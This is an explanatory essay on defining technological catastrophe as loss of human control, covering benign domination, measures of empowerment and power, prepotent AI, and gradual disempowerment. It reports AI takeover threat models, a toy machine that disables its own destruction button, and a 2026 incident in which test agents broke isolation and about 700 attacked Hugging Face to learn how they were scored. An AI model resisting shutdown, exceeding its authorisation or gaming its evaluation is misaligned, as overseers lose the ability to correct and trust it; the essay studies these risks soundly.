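# Loss of human control over the environment as a definition of technological catastrophe, and whether benign domination counts

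## What the definition says and where the idea comes from

A technological catastrophe is a disaster caused by a human invention. People usually judge a disaster by how many people are killed or injured and how much money and land are lost. The control definition also counts a technology as catastrophic if it ends human dominance, whatever happens to people afterwards. Human dominance is the present situation, in which human aims usually prevail when they conflict with those of any other species or machine. Most of the debate concerns artificial intelligence, the invention people most readily imagine as a rival, but the definition is not specific to AI.

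Dominance depends on control over the environment. An agent or group has this control when it can choose which of several possible states its surroundings end up in. A town that can either dam its river or leave it alone has control over the river in this sense, whichever it chooses. Mathematical measures of this ability also exist.

Suppose a town builds a dam that bursts and kills ten thousand people. Judged by the death toll, that is a catastrophe, but the survivors can still hold an inquiry and decide whether to build again, so they keep control. Now suppose a machine takes over the world's water, farms and armies, and overrules people whenever it disagrees with them. Under the control definition, this is a catastrophe even if the machine manages everything so well that nobody is worse fed or dies sooner.

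A sufficiently kind machine might never come into open conflict with anyone, so human dominance has to depend on who would win if a conflict arose. People could therefore lose their dominance without any visible event, whereas a rising death toll would be noticed before long.

Human extinction meets the definition because it leaves no one to make choices. It is also the standard example of an existential catastrophe, an event that destroys most of the value or potential of humanity's future. The technology most often discussed is superintelligence. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field.

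### Four combinations of control and welfare

Whether people keep control and whether they fare well are separate matters, which gives four cases.

| | People well off | People badly off |
|---|---|---|
| **Control kept** | Ordinary technical progress. No catastrophe on either test. | A burst dam, or a war that people start and can end. Catastrophe by the toll. |
| **Control lost** | Benign domination. Catastrophe by the control definition only. | Machines exterminate or enslave people. Catastrophe on both tests. |

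The sensible reading of the definition is that loss of control is sufficient for catastrophe, but that other things, such as mass death, can be sufficient too. If loss of control were the only test, a war that killed a billion people but left the survivors in charge of the planet would not count as a catastrophe, and hardly anyone would accept that. On the sensible reading, both camps can agree about the war, so it need not be a second point of disagreement.

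They also agree about machines that harm people, though for different reasons. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives two examples of a superintelligent system pursuing a worthy goal. In one, the system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it induces tumours in every living person to run its drug trials. In the other, it is told to reverse ocean acidification, and it releases a catalyst that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, suffocating everybody. People lose both control and their lives in each example, so neither example shows which loss makes the event a catastrophe.

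Benign domination is a state in which a more powerful agent decides humanity's future and treats people well. Judgments of it differ sharply. In *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, the ecologist Pueyo (2018) reports that the discussion had settled on two possibilities, a hostile superintelligence and a friendly one, and that most writers expected the worst imaginable consequences from the first and the best imaginable from the second. If the friendly machine also rules, the control definition counts that best outcome as a catastrophe. Pueyo does not share the enthusiasm for friendly superintelligence. He calls a world under it a techno-utopia and sees technocracy in it. Sparrow goes further and calls the arrival of such a machine disastrous however well it behaves, because people would no longer be free.

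"Well off" also needs a careful definition. Russell points out that a machine with an apparently harmless goal, such as raising scores on happiness surveys, can reach it by improving people's circumstances or by changing what they want and expect. He thinks the second is much easier for a machine that is in contact with them for hours every day. People who report contentment because a machine has changed them in this way are a doubtful example of benign domination. A clear example would be people who are healthy, safe and content by the standards they held before the machine took over.

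### Human dominance and the second species argument

Russell comes close to the control definition's wording when he writes that "our control over our environment and over other species" results from our intelligence. He offers this as the source of a worry he calls the gorilla problem, not as a definition of catastrophe. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". The problem is whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

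Supremacy is a rank that only one party can hold, whereas autonomy means running one's own affairs, which many parties can do at once. A troop of gorillas in a large, well-guarded forest has no supremacy, but day to day it does largely as it likes. The control definition concerns supremacy, and one crux in the dispute over benign domination is whether losing supremacy matters if some autonomy survives.

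Why should intelligence decide the rank? Richard Ngo gives the fullest answer among these writers. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, starts from what intelligence lets people do together: coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology. Through these, humans control the world to a greater extent than any other species. AIs will eventually surpass people at the very tasks by which people maintain and exert that control. If the AIs do not want to obey, humanity may become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. Ngo calls this the second species argument and breaks it into four claims, which he thinks have a significant chance of coming true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

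- People will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves.
- These AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
- Their goals will conflict with human ones.
- Developing such AIs will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

In this argument, the harm comes from the conflict of goals. Benign domination is the case where control still passes to the AI but the goals don't conflict. Ngo's condition about obedience also matters, because an AI that does what people tell it, and stops when told, is a powerful tool whose owners have kept control. Benign domination therefore requires an AI that is kind but not obedient. In much of the writing on "friendly" AI, it is unclear whether "friendly" means kind or obedient.

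*Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024; "x-risk" is short for existential risk), by the research group AI Impacts, gives a shorter version of the argument. It describes human dominance as meaning that when humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, what humans want tends to prevail. Humans can be dominant without winning every such conflict; a farmer may lose a field of maize to elephants. The paper attributes this dominance to superior cognitive ability. It concludes that if something with still greater ability appears, people will no longer decide what the future holds, and most of the future's value will be lost.

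That last sentence contains two predictions, a loss of control and a loss of value. The first is enough to meet the control definition, but an existential catastrophe requires both. People who think benign domination is acceptable deny that losing control leads to losing value, so they can accept all the claims about gorillas and intelligence and still dispute the final clause.

AI Impacts lists three objections to the link between intelligence and dominance. First, elephants are far cleverer than moths, yet it is hard to say that elephants dominate moths in any sense. Second, the term "cognitive abilities" is too broad, since a calculator is better than every human at arithmetic but does not dominate anyone. Third, human dominance may come less from the individual brain than from culture, the store of knowledge that people pass on through speech, writing and artifacts.

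The calculator example is the easiest to answer. Russell replies that skill at arithmetic does not equip anything to take over the world, and he says the same of horses' greater strength. He adds that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits, yet their survival depends on human permission. It is therefore unnecessary to rank minds overall. The abilities that matter are those that settle conflicts, such as planning, persuasion, invention and organisation. Elephants and moths differ in intelligence, but neither has much of these abilities.

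The objection from culture has more force. If dominance comes from accumulated knowledge and cooperation, a single brilliant machine would not dominate, just as a single brilliant human alone on an island would not. But a population of machines still could, because machines that can read what people have written and teach one another would share those advantages. Ngo already attributes human control to coordination and technology, and he expects copying and cultural learning among many AIs to be important on the way to superintelligence.

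A machine could be able to dominate humans without wanting to, just as capable advisers often serve less intelligent leaders without trying to replace them. This is a good reason to doubt that superior intelligence leads to conquest. It is a weaker reason to think that human dominance would survive, because dominance depends on who would win a conflict. A leader whose adviser could overrule them at any moment stays in charge only because the adviser prefers not to.

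Gorillas are a poor test of the control definition, however, because wild gorillas have lost habitat and lives to humans as well as any say in what happens to them. Russell supposes that, if they could speak, they would describe their situation very negatively, and no doubt they would, but their case is closer to domination by machines that harm people. A better comparison for benign domination is the domestic animal, whose owner feeds and shelters it and decides everything, and the early writers on the subject used this comparison from the start.

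### Butler, Turing and Minsky

On 13 June 1863, Samuel Butler, later known for the novel *Erewhon*, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius" in the *Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Darwin Among the Machines* applied the theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to machinery. Butler wrote that machines are a new kingdom of life, in which usefulness to people plays the role that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He wrote that people are breeding their own successors by improving machines, and that in time man will be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

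Butler expected life under the machines to be comfortable. He reasoned that people generally treat their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep with great kindness, and that machines would have a practical reason to do the same, because they would need people to build, feed and repair them. He thought humanity would be "probably better off" domesticated under the machines' "beneficent rule" than in its present wild state. Yet two paragraphs later he called for "war to the death" against machines of every sort.

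Butler gives no sign of having changed his mind that people would be comfortable under the machines. He calls the evil servitude and bondage and doesn't mention suffering, so in effect he counts benign domination as a catastrophe, as the control definition does. He also offers a test for whether people have already lost control. If they reply that they cannot now destroy the machines, that proves their servitude has begun. The letter is a short satire, with a mock-learned footnote on the vestigial organs of the tobacco pipe, so it should not be relied on too heavily as doctrine. Its optimism also depends on a condition Butler mentions, which is that the machines need people in order to reproduce. Once they can reproduce without people, self-interest no longer guarantees that they will treat people kindly.

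*Erewhon* (1872) returned to the quarrel and depicted two opposing parties. In Russell's account, the anti-machinists warn that human bondage will arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches", and they win and destroy the machines. Their opponents' one serious reply is that machines are extra limbs of the human body. If that were so, humans would no more lose control to powerful machines than a man loses control to his own arm. Russell thinks Butler was ambivalent, since he mocks the Erewhonians for being argued out of their machinery and then describes their life without it as almost idyllic.

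In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as Butler's novel had described, but he did not say in that passage how people would then fare. In another broadcast that year, which Russell also quotes, Turing said that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by switching off the power at strategic moments, the species would feel greatly humbled. That humiliation falls outside the control definition, because people would still be in control.

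By 1970 the worry had appeared in *Life*, a popular magazine. For *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, Darrach (1970) interviewed Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI research. They discussed computers in charge of a nation's economy or its nuclear defences. Such a machine could destroy the social order or mankind if it ever put its own efficiency above its ethical obligations. Minsky said that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. He added, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

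Minsky, like Butler, imagines humans as household animals, but for him domestication is the lucky result of a disaster that has already happened. Darrach's next sentence begins "But even if no such catastrophe were to occur". The phrase most naturally refers to everything just described, including humans being kept as pets, though Darrach may have meant only the destruction of society. Not everyone in the field was alarmed by the prospect. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whom Darrach consulted for reassurance, said he hoped that people and machines could work together without conflict. If they could not, and he had to choose a side, he would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose.

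## What it means to control an environment, and how to measure it

Only some kinds of power are zero-sum, meaning that people must lose whatever machines gain. Talk of machines "taking control", from Butler to Minsky, suggests that all power is like this. The distinction matters for benign domination, because a kind ruler might leave people able to do more than they can now.

### Power to and power over

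Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, starts from two meanings of the word "power". One agent has power over another if it can get the other to do things it would not otherwise do. An agent has power to do things if it is capable of a broad range of actions. Bales is most interested in the capability to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning.

Power over someone need not harm them. Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen the example of a basketball coach who sets the training and assigns the positions. The players consent to this and gain from it, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales therefore uses "domination" only for power over someone that is illegitimate. Domination always has a loser, whereas people can gain the power to do things without anyone losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer becomes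 rich and can do more, and the patients can do more too.

A quick argument that AI will disempower humanity fails because it confuses power to do things with power over people. It starts from the usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power, which is that money, computers and energy are useful for almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. That is a reason to seek power to do things, and it doesn't directly follow that people will lose power.

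Bales then looks for premises that would close the gap. Some resources are scarce, so an AI that acquires land or minerals may leave less for people, and stealing may be easier than producing. An AI could also use its abilities to gain power over people, either to make them work for it or to stop them shutting it down. But a system strong enough to subdue humanity may not need human labour or be threatened by human resistance. Only systems of middling strength, in Bales's "Goldilocks zone", would have both the means and the motive, and he is unsure that such a zone exists. Force would also have to gain the AI more than trade would, and between nations it often does not. The system's goals would have to be ambitious too. An AI that must make as much money as possible, with no time limit, might have a reason to run civilisation, but one that only has to advise on a single share purchase in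 the next minute has none.

Scarcity matters most when agents seek the highest levels of power. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (2020), an online essay, the AI researcher Alexander Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, that are each rewarded for gaining power. They have identical instructions, but they compete because Ogre cannot use the resources that Giant holds. Turner writes, "They can't both be king." Any number of people can benefit from a cure for cancer, but if two parties want different futures for one planet, at most one of them gets its way. AI systems could therefore greatly expand what people can do day to day and still end human dominance.

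Bales calls this last kind of loss disenfranchisement, meaning humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He distinguishes it from domination and from incapacitation, the loss of the ability to build a decent life. He assumes AI systems that do not care whether people flourish, which excludes a kind ruler, but his terms still apply to one. Benign domination would disenfranchise people without incapacitating them. Whether it would also dominate them, in his sense, depends on what makes power illegitimate. On one view he reports, power over people is domination unless the holder uses it for their benefit, so a truly kind ruler would not dominate them. Republican political theorists hold instead that a ruler dominates people if they cannot check its power, however kindly it uses that power.

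### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that even people who write at length about "loss of control" seldom define control. They define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable, which excludes travelling faster than light. They must also not be a foregone conclusion, which excludes the sun rising every morning, even though people would wish it to.

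On this account, control depends on whether people get what they set out to get, not on how many other things they command. A farmer who has a good harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing every sheep. For the same reason, Chin and colleagues do not require people to control AI systems, so long as people keep control of the things they care about.

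A heating system illustrates their conditions for control. Someone must be able to set the temperature and change it later. The system needs a working feedback loop that measures the temperature, selects a response and carries it out. It also needs enough capacity to handle the disturbances it will meet, which writers on cybernetics call requisite variety. A heater that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. In larger systems, the parts have goals of their own, which must fit the system's goals wherever the two interact. A delivery company's drivers may dislike some of its aims, but the parcels won't arrive unless the drivers' goals fit the company's where deliveries depend on them.

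Control also comes in levels. Operational goals, such as loading one truck, serve tactical goals, which serve strategic goals, which in turn serve ideals, the long-term reasons for pursuing the rest. An agent can control one goal and not another, even when one is a means to the other. It also matters whether the agent is a single person, an organised group or the whole of humanity. Benign domination would split control between levels in an unusual way, since people might run their own kitchens, careers and perhaps cities but have no say in humanity's strategy.

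People can lose control in this sense without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence, where judges become less able to reach sound verdicts even though no machine has gained any authority over the court. A prepotent technology is one that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that people could not stop. It might also end human control without ruling anyone.

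The clause about foregone conclusions also distinguishes between two kinds of benevolent machines. If a machine carries out whatever people decide, they are still setting goals and reaching them, so they are in control. But people are not in control if a machine works out what would be best for them and delivers it whatever they do. They benefit from the result, but they don't control it any more than they control the sunrise.

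One objection, which Chin and colleagues trace to Lee (2021), is that humanity cannot lose control because it never had any. Chin and colleagues grant that nobody has absolute control, since sensors fail, capacity runs out and anyone who delegates a task gives up some power over it. But a country that usually gets the harvest it planned for is better placed than one that never does, and human dominance requires only that kind of advantage.

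### Empowerment

Chin and colleagues leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to the context, so their account does not produce a number. Researchers on artificial agents have proposed several numerical measures. One of the best known is in *Empowerment* (2005), by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, who wanted a single measure of how well placed an agent is that would suit a bacterium near sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank. They argued that all three share the advantage of having more options. Strategy in the board game Othello had similarly improved when players learned to value "mobility", the number of moves open to them.

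Counting moves is not enough, because different actions may have the same result and one action may have several. Klyubin and colleagues therefore turned to the theory of communication. They treat an agent's actions as a message that the agent sends into the world, and they calculate how much of the message could arrive:

Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

A is the agent's action and S′ is the state of affairs afterwards. I(A; S′), the mutual information, is the number of bits that the later state reveals, on average, about which action the agent took:

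I(A; S′) = Σ p(a) p(s′|a) log₂ [ p(s′|a) / p(s′) ]

The sum is over every action a and every later state s′. The maximum is over every possible probability distribution p(a) over the agent's actions, so empowerment describes what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

A panel of eight buttons, each of which brings about a different future, would give humanity 3 bits of empowerment. If people press each button with probability 1/8, each future has a probability of 1/8 beforehand and 1 once its button is known to have been pressed, so the logarithm is log₂ 8 = 3 for every button. No other way of choosing buttons gives a higher average. If somebody cuts the wires, the choice of button no longer affects the probability of any future, so the fraction inside the logarithm is 1 and empowerment is 0.

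In the original version, S′ is the reading of the agent's own sensors. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, the neuron adds nothing to the patient's empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon can see it fire. This suits a robot that has to learn from its own experience, but it would be a serious flaw when assessing benign domination. A ruler could connect the eight buttons to eight convincing films, and people would have 3 bits of control over what they saw but none over what happened. A measure of human control therefore has to use the real state of the world for S′, as later writers do.

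Even then the measure can go badly wrong, because it counts influence over things people don't care about. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) observe that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. A machine could therefore greatly increase people's empowerment by giving them influence over dust. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals, three steps in which to act and a board of seven switches that affect nothing else. One machine frees the switches and blocks all four goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or leave them all alone, which makes eight options, or 3 bits, and 9 bits over three steps. A second machine freezes the switches and lets the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of the four goals at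 one of three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and only about 3.7 bits.

So empowerment is higher under the machine that makes every goal unattainable, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the gap grows without limit as the board gets bigger. A ruler that made every important decision and gave its subjects endless games would score very well on this measure.

### Attainable value and objective catastrophe

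The obvious remedy is to bring goals into the measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal by a reward function R, which gives every state of the world a score. V*(s) is the best total score that an agent starting in state s could collect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The average of V* over many goals tells us how well placed the agent is before we know what it wants. Their measure adjusts this average:

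POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V*(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the score for the starting state, which the agent can't influence. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For the panel, suppose there are eight possible goals, each of which values a different future at 1 and the other seven at 0. While the buttons work, each goal has a button that gives 1, so the average attainable value is 1. If somebody fixes the outcome at the fifth future, the attainable value is still 1 for one goal but 0 for the other seven, so the average is 1/8.

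Turner's essay builds a definition of catastrophe on this idea. He points out that anything is a catastrophe for some goal. Tying one's shoes, for example, is a catastrophe for an agent that values only universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. He calls such cases value-specific. An objective catastrophe, by contrast, destroys the ability of a great many agents to get what they want, whatever that is. The agents don't have to be present, just as breaking a fish tank ruins it for fish even if no fish were in it.

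Turner thinks that most human catastrophes are objective. People with energy, resources, time and competence can usually build something good again, so they most need to keep the ability to build. He considers a trauma that leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't harm trout or machines. The same trauma would ruin people's ability to make red cubes or to stay alive, so he argues that they have lost power in general, and that the example doesn't show human values to be unusually delicate.

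A reader of *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* raised the problem of benign domination, commenting that its definition of catastrophe seemed to be less about harm than about taking control away from humans, which would happen even in the best case, where a friendly AI took over. Turner replied that a powerful agent that helps people get what they want does not destroy their ability to get it, so it is not a catastrophe by his definition. Both could be right, depending on whether the friendly AI carries out people's requests or makes their decisions for them.

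### Eight buttons under four regimes

The panel shows how much this matters. In the table, "present control" is people's current empowerment, and "secure control" is the empowerment they would keep if the ruler stopped cooperating.

| | Value people receive | Present control | Average attainable value | Secure control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People press the buttons and nobody can stop them** | 1 | 3 bits | 1 | 3 bits |
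| **A ruler grants every request** | 1 | 3 bits | 1 | 0 bits |
| **A ruler itself picks the future people want** | 1 | 0 bits | 1/8 | 0 bits |
| **Ruin, worth 0 on every goal** | 0 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 bits |

People fare equally well whether they rule themselves, make requests that a ruler grants, or leave the ruler to choose, so welfare alone doesn't distinguish these arrangements. Present control distinguishes the ruler that chooses from the ruler that grants requests, but it is the same under the ruler that grants requests as under human self-government. Only secure control distinguishes those two, because the ruler could change its mind. The buttons would then stop working, and people's control would fall from 3 bits to 0 even though they had done nothing differently.

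Human dominance gives the same result as secure control, because it depends on who would win a conflict. The control definition therefore counts both rulers as catastrophes. Turner's reply to his reader works for the ruler that grants requests, since the average attainable value stays at 1. It works less well for the ruler that chooses, which makes seven of the eight goals unattainable and leaves only the one people have. A defender of benign domination can say that nobody wants the other seven futures, so nobody misses them. An opponent can answer that people's preferences change. If they come to prefer the second future after the ruler has settled on the fifth, the value they receive drops from 1 to 0 and they can do nothing about it.

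The table's figure of 1/8 assumes that the ruler's choice stays fixed while people's goals vary. If the ruler instead watched people closely and switched to the second future as soon as they wanted it, people would get 1 for every goal. Their empowerment would still be 0, because empowerment counts only actions, not wishes. By Chin and colleagues' account, such people come close to being in control, since they set goals and get them, and mathematics can't settle which of these verdicts is right.

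The other assumption is that no goal favours ruin. Turner and colleagues warn that their measure is sensitive to the distribution of goals. If the only rewarded state is a dead end, an agent has the most power there. A more neutral choice gives every state an independent random score between 0 and 1. The best of eight available futures then has an expected score of 8/9. A single fixed future has an expected score of 1/2, and so does ruin, because it gets a random score like every other state. With goals chosen this way, a ruler that gives people exactly what they want scores no higher than ruin. The measure gives sensible results about catastrophe only after somebody has decided which goals are worth counting, which is a value judgment.

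### Measuring the power of a whole population

Humanity is not a single agent with one panel. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a measure that begins with individuals and adds them up. For each person and each possible goal they take C, the probability that the person would reach the goal if they pursued it, reduced somewhat for delay. The person's power, in bits, is

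I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over the possible goals. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, which for eight buttons is again 3. The exponent ζ is greater than 1 and favours reliability, and Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it at 2. A choice between two certain outcomes is then worth log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes between them, is worth log₂(4 × 1/4), or nothing. Empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

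C also depends on how people actually behave, including their mistakes. Suppose somebody secretly rewires the eight buttons so that each one brings about a future labelled on another. Empowerment is still 3 bits, and the best attainable value is still 1, because a person who knew the wiring could get any future. But people who trust the labels get the wrong future every time, so C is 0 for every goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about goal revelation, which is how much an observer learns from the course of events about what a person was trying to achieve. In one example, goal revelation is 0.9 bits both for a working interface and for one with its two outcomes swapped, although people succeed 90 per cent of the time with the first and never with the second. Even in 1,000 random simulated environments without rewiring or useless switches, the state with the most empowerment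 also had the most goal revelation only 57.8 per cent of the time.

To combine individuals, Heitzig and Potham use the formula

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum runs over people and ξ sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, two people who have 1 bit each give a total of 0. If one has 3 bits and the other has none, the total falls to about −0.17, even though there are more bits altogether. No gain to one of the two, however large, makes up for the other's loss of a last bit. Further steps combine these totals over time and across uncertain outcomes, again with a penalty for bad periods and bad luck. The formula records a kind of loss that the control definition leaves out. If a single human dictator held the whole panel, human dominance would be intact, while nearly everyone's power would be gone. Helping one person can also cost another. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint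 in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of computer-generated environments.

An earlier version of the proposal comes closer to secure control. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) models people as planning for the worst action that the machine's binding commitments allow. The ruler that intends to grant every request has promised nothing, so people expect that it may ignore any button they press. If they act on that expectation alone, they have no reason to prefer one button and will press at random. Each goal is then achieved one time in eight. With ζ = 2, a person's power is log₂(8 × 1/64), or −3 bits. A commitment that the ruler could not break would raise it to 3 bits. Heitzig and Potham say that they chose this assumption to give machines a reason to make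 commitments, not because people think this way. The assumption does not explain how anyone could hold a stronger party to its commitments.

All these formulas measure what people can do and leave out what a machine could do to them. In one of the toy models that Heitzig and Potham analyse, a machine built to increase human power usually lets people pause it but disables the button that would destroy it, because destroying it would permanently remove help that some of their power depends on. Such a machine might also give people false beliefs about one another where true beliefs would make their goals harder to reach. And it might gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. Heitzig and Potham call it debatable whether this last outcome is a problem, provided that people's own power is growing. Under the control definition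 it is the central problem, because people's power, measured in bits, could grow every year even after they had become unable to stop the machine.

For systems already in use, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a check that needs only records of how people use them. It compares how often people reach the goal they were pursuing with how often a goal would be satisfied by chance. On the eight-button panel, where the chance rate is 1/8, people who always succeed score 3 bits, and people who succeed one time in eight score 0. They recommend the check for monitoring but not as a training target, because a system rewarded on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement. Their proofs assume that the machine does not know the person's goal, so the check would miss a machine ruler that guessed the goal correctly and fulfilled it without anyone pressing a button.

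The measures also don't capture where people's goals come from. Bales mentions in a note that AI systems could steer civilisation indirectly by shaping human beliefs and preferences. On the panel, a ruler could leave all eight buttons connected and persuade everybody to want the fifth future. People would then press the fifth button voluntarily. Their empowerment would still be 3 bits and their average attainable value would still be 1, even though the ruler had chosen the outcome.

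## How a technology could take control from humanity, and why that could be fatal

People could lose control over their environment suddenly, to a technology nobody can stop, or slowly, as economies and governments no longer need them. Neither route requires a hostile machine. Losing control would not automatically cause human extinction, so anyone who thinks it would be fatal has to explain why.

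### Technology that nobody can stop

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) introduced the idea of a prepotent technology, one that is unstoppable and transforms the Earth at least as much as humanity has. Humanity's impact includes the agricultural and industrial revolutions, so an unstoppable machine that only diverted one river would not qualify.

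"Unstoppable" means that people could not halt or reverse the change even if they all agreed to. This excludes changes that continue only because people disagree, or because each waits for somebody else to act. Decades of diplomacy have not ended the burning of coal and oil, which is changing the climate, but people could stop if they all chose to. A machine that copied itself across the sea floor might continue whatever people chose. A change can also be unstoppable even if people can steer it. People would gain a great deal by persuading a prepotent machine to build its factories in deserts and spare the farmland, but they would not have stopped it from building them.

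A technology does not have to be harmful to be prepotent. A machine that turned the Sahara into forest, ended hunger and ignored all objections could be prepotent. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" only if the human species could not survive it, because they expect people to agree more readily about survival than about what benefits humanity. By that standard, even a cruel ruler would not be misaligned if it kept the species alive. A benign machine that could overrule everyone but left cities, farms and forests as it found them would not be prepotent, because it would transform nothing. The control definition would still count it as a catastrophe, because it would end human dominance.

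Critch and Krueger describe three abilities that might each make an AI technology prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, which means doing independent research and engineering better than all the world's top scientists, engineers and industrial experts combined. A system with this ability could build prepotent machines, or expand its own industry until people could resist it no better than other animals can resist human industry. The second is fast replication. A virus can kill a much larger organism by taking apart its cells to make copies of itself. Machines that copied themselves and used up resources faster than governments could respond might destroy civilisation in a similar way. The third is social skill, which a system could use to persuade nations to hand over their resources, all at once or gradually. As evidence that words can do such damage, Critch and Krueger cite the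 Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one man's influential language at a time of political unrest.

A virus can harm its host without intelligence or malice if it gets past the immune system. Similarly, a system could be prepotent while being worse than people at most things, so Critch and Krueger avoid making superintelligence the starting point for concern. This widens Ngo's second species argument, in which humans lose their position to something more intelligent, because a replicating machine might take that position without general intelligence.

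Ill will isn't necessary either. Critch and Krueger quote a 1960 warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics. Wiener wrote that the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. That owner could still switch the factory off, but Wiener worried more about machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to intervene. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) also conclude that ill will is unnecessary, although they add that not every capable AI has to seek power.

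A technology that takes control from humanity could consist of several machines built by different groups. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-makers, whether or not they cooperate. In one of their examples, a company deploys a powerful system that lacks one key ability. Another group then publishes an algorithm from which the system learns that ability. The system becomes prepotent while already in use, though neither group intended this, and people might not notice when they lose the power to stop it.

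A much smaller loss of control occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the AI company OpenAI. The agents in the test were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the AI evaluator METR, reports that their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. The attack began on 11 July and wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on the 12th. METR does not know why so many ended together, so the timing doesn't prove that anyone stopped them. Still, the agents' activity declined within days, and people could later study more than 70,000 of their messages and files and about 1,300 records of their reasoning.

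The agents had acted without authorisation, but they had not transformed the Earth, and people could still stop them. The investigators' main difficulty was the amount of material. They had to delegate much of the reading to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In a larger incident, people might depend on machines to find out whether humans were still in control.

### Losing control without a takeover

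*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which humanity loses control without any machine rebelling. In this future, AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for one job after another, until people have little influence over the economy, culture or the state.

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why these institutions serve people as well as they do. People steer them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. But the institutions also need people to work, pay taxes, fight wars and pass on ideas, which gives even a selfish ruler a reason to keep the population fed and fairly cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering. It is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

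People influence what the economy produces mainly by spending their wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American national income, and about 60 per cent of that income pays for labour. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody wants their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes elsewhere, and producers have less reason to make what people want. This can happen without any firm intending it, because a firm that insists on human oversight of every decision will lose business to a faster competitor that doesn't. Workers and employers will also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, which will speed up the replacement.

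Governments have similar reasons to stop relying on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI profits to today's oil states, which can listen less to their people because they depend less on taxing them. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and automated forces might remove that check. Elections could continue, but the winners would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means.

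An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, which put a crude limit on how harmful culture could become. Once AI systems can create ideas and spread them among themselves, an idea can flourish without being good for any human community. People may also come to prefer AI friends, advisers and partners because their patience is unlimited, and so hear about the world mostly from machines.

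Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy institution to correct a failing one can move the problem instead of solving it. If people lost their wages, for instance, the government could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. Citizens would then depend entirely on a government that no longer depended on them, and the government could use the payments to put pressure on them. Companies could meanwhile use their new wealth to influence the law and public opinion.

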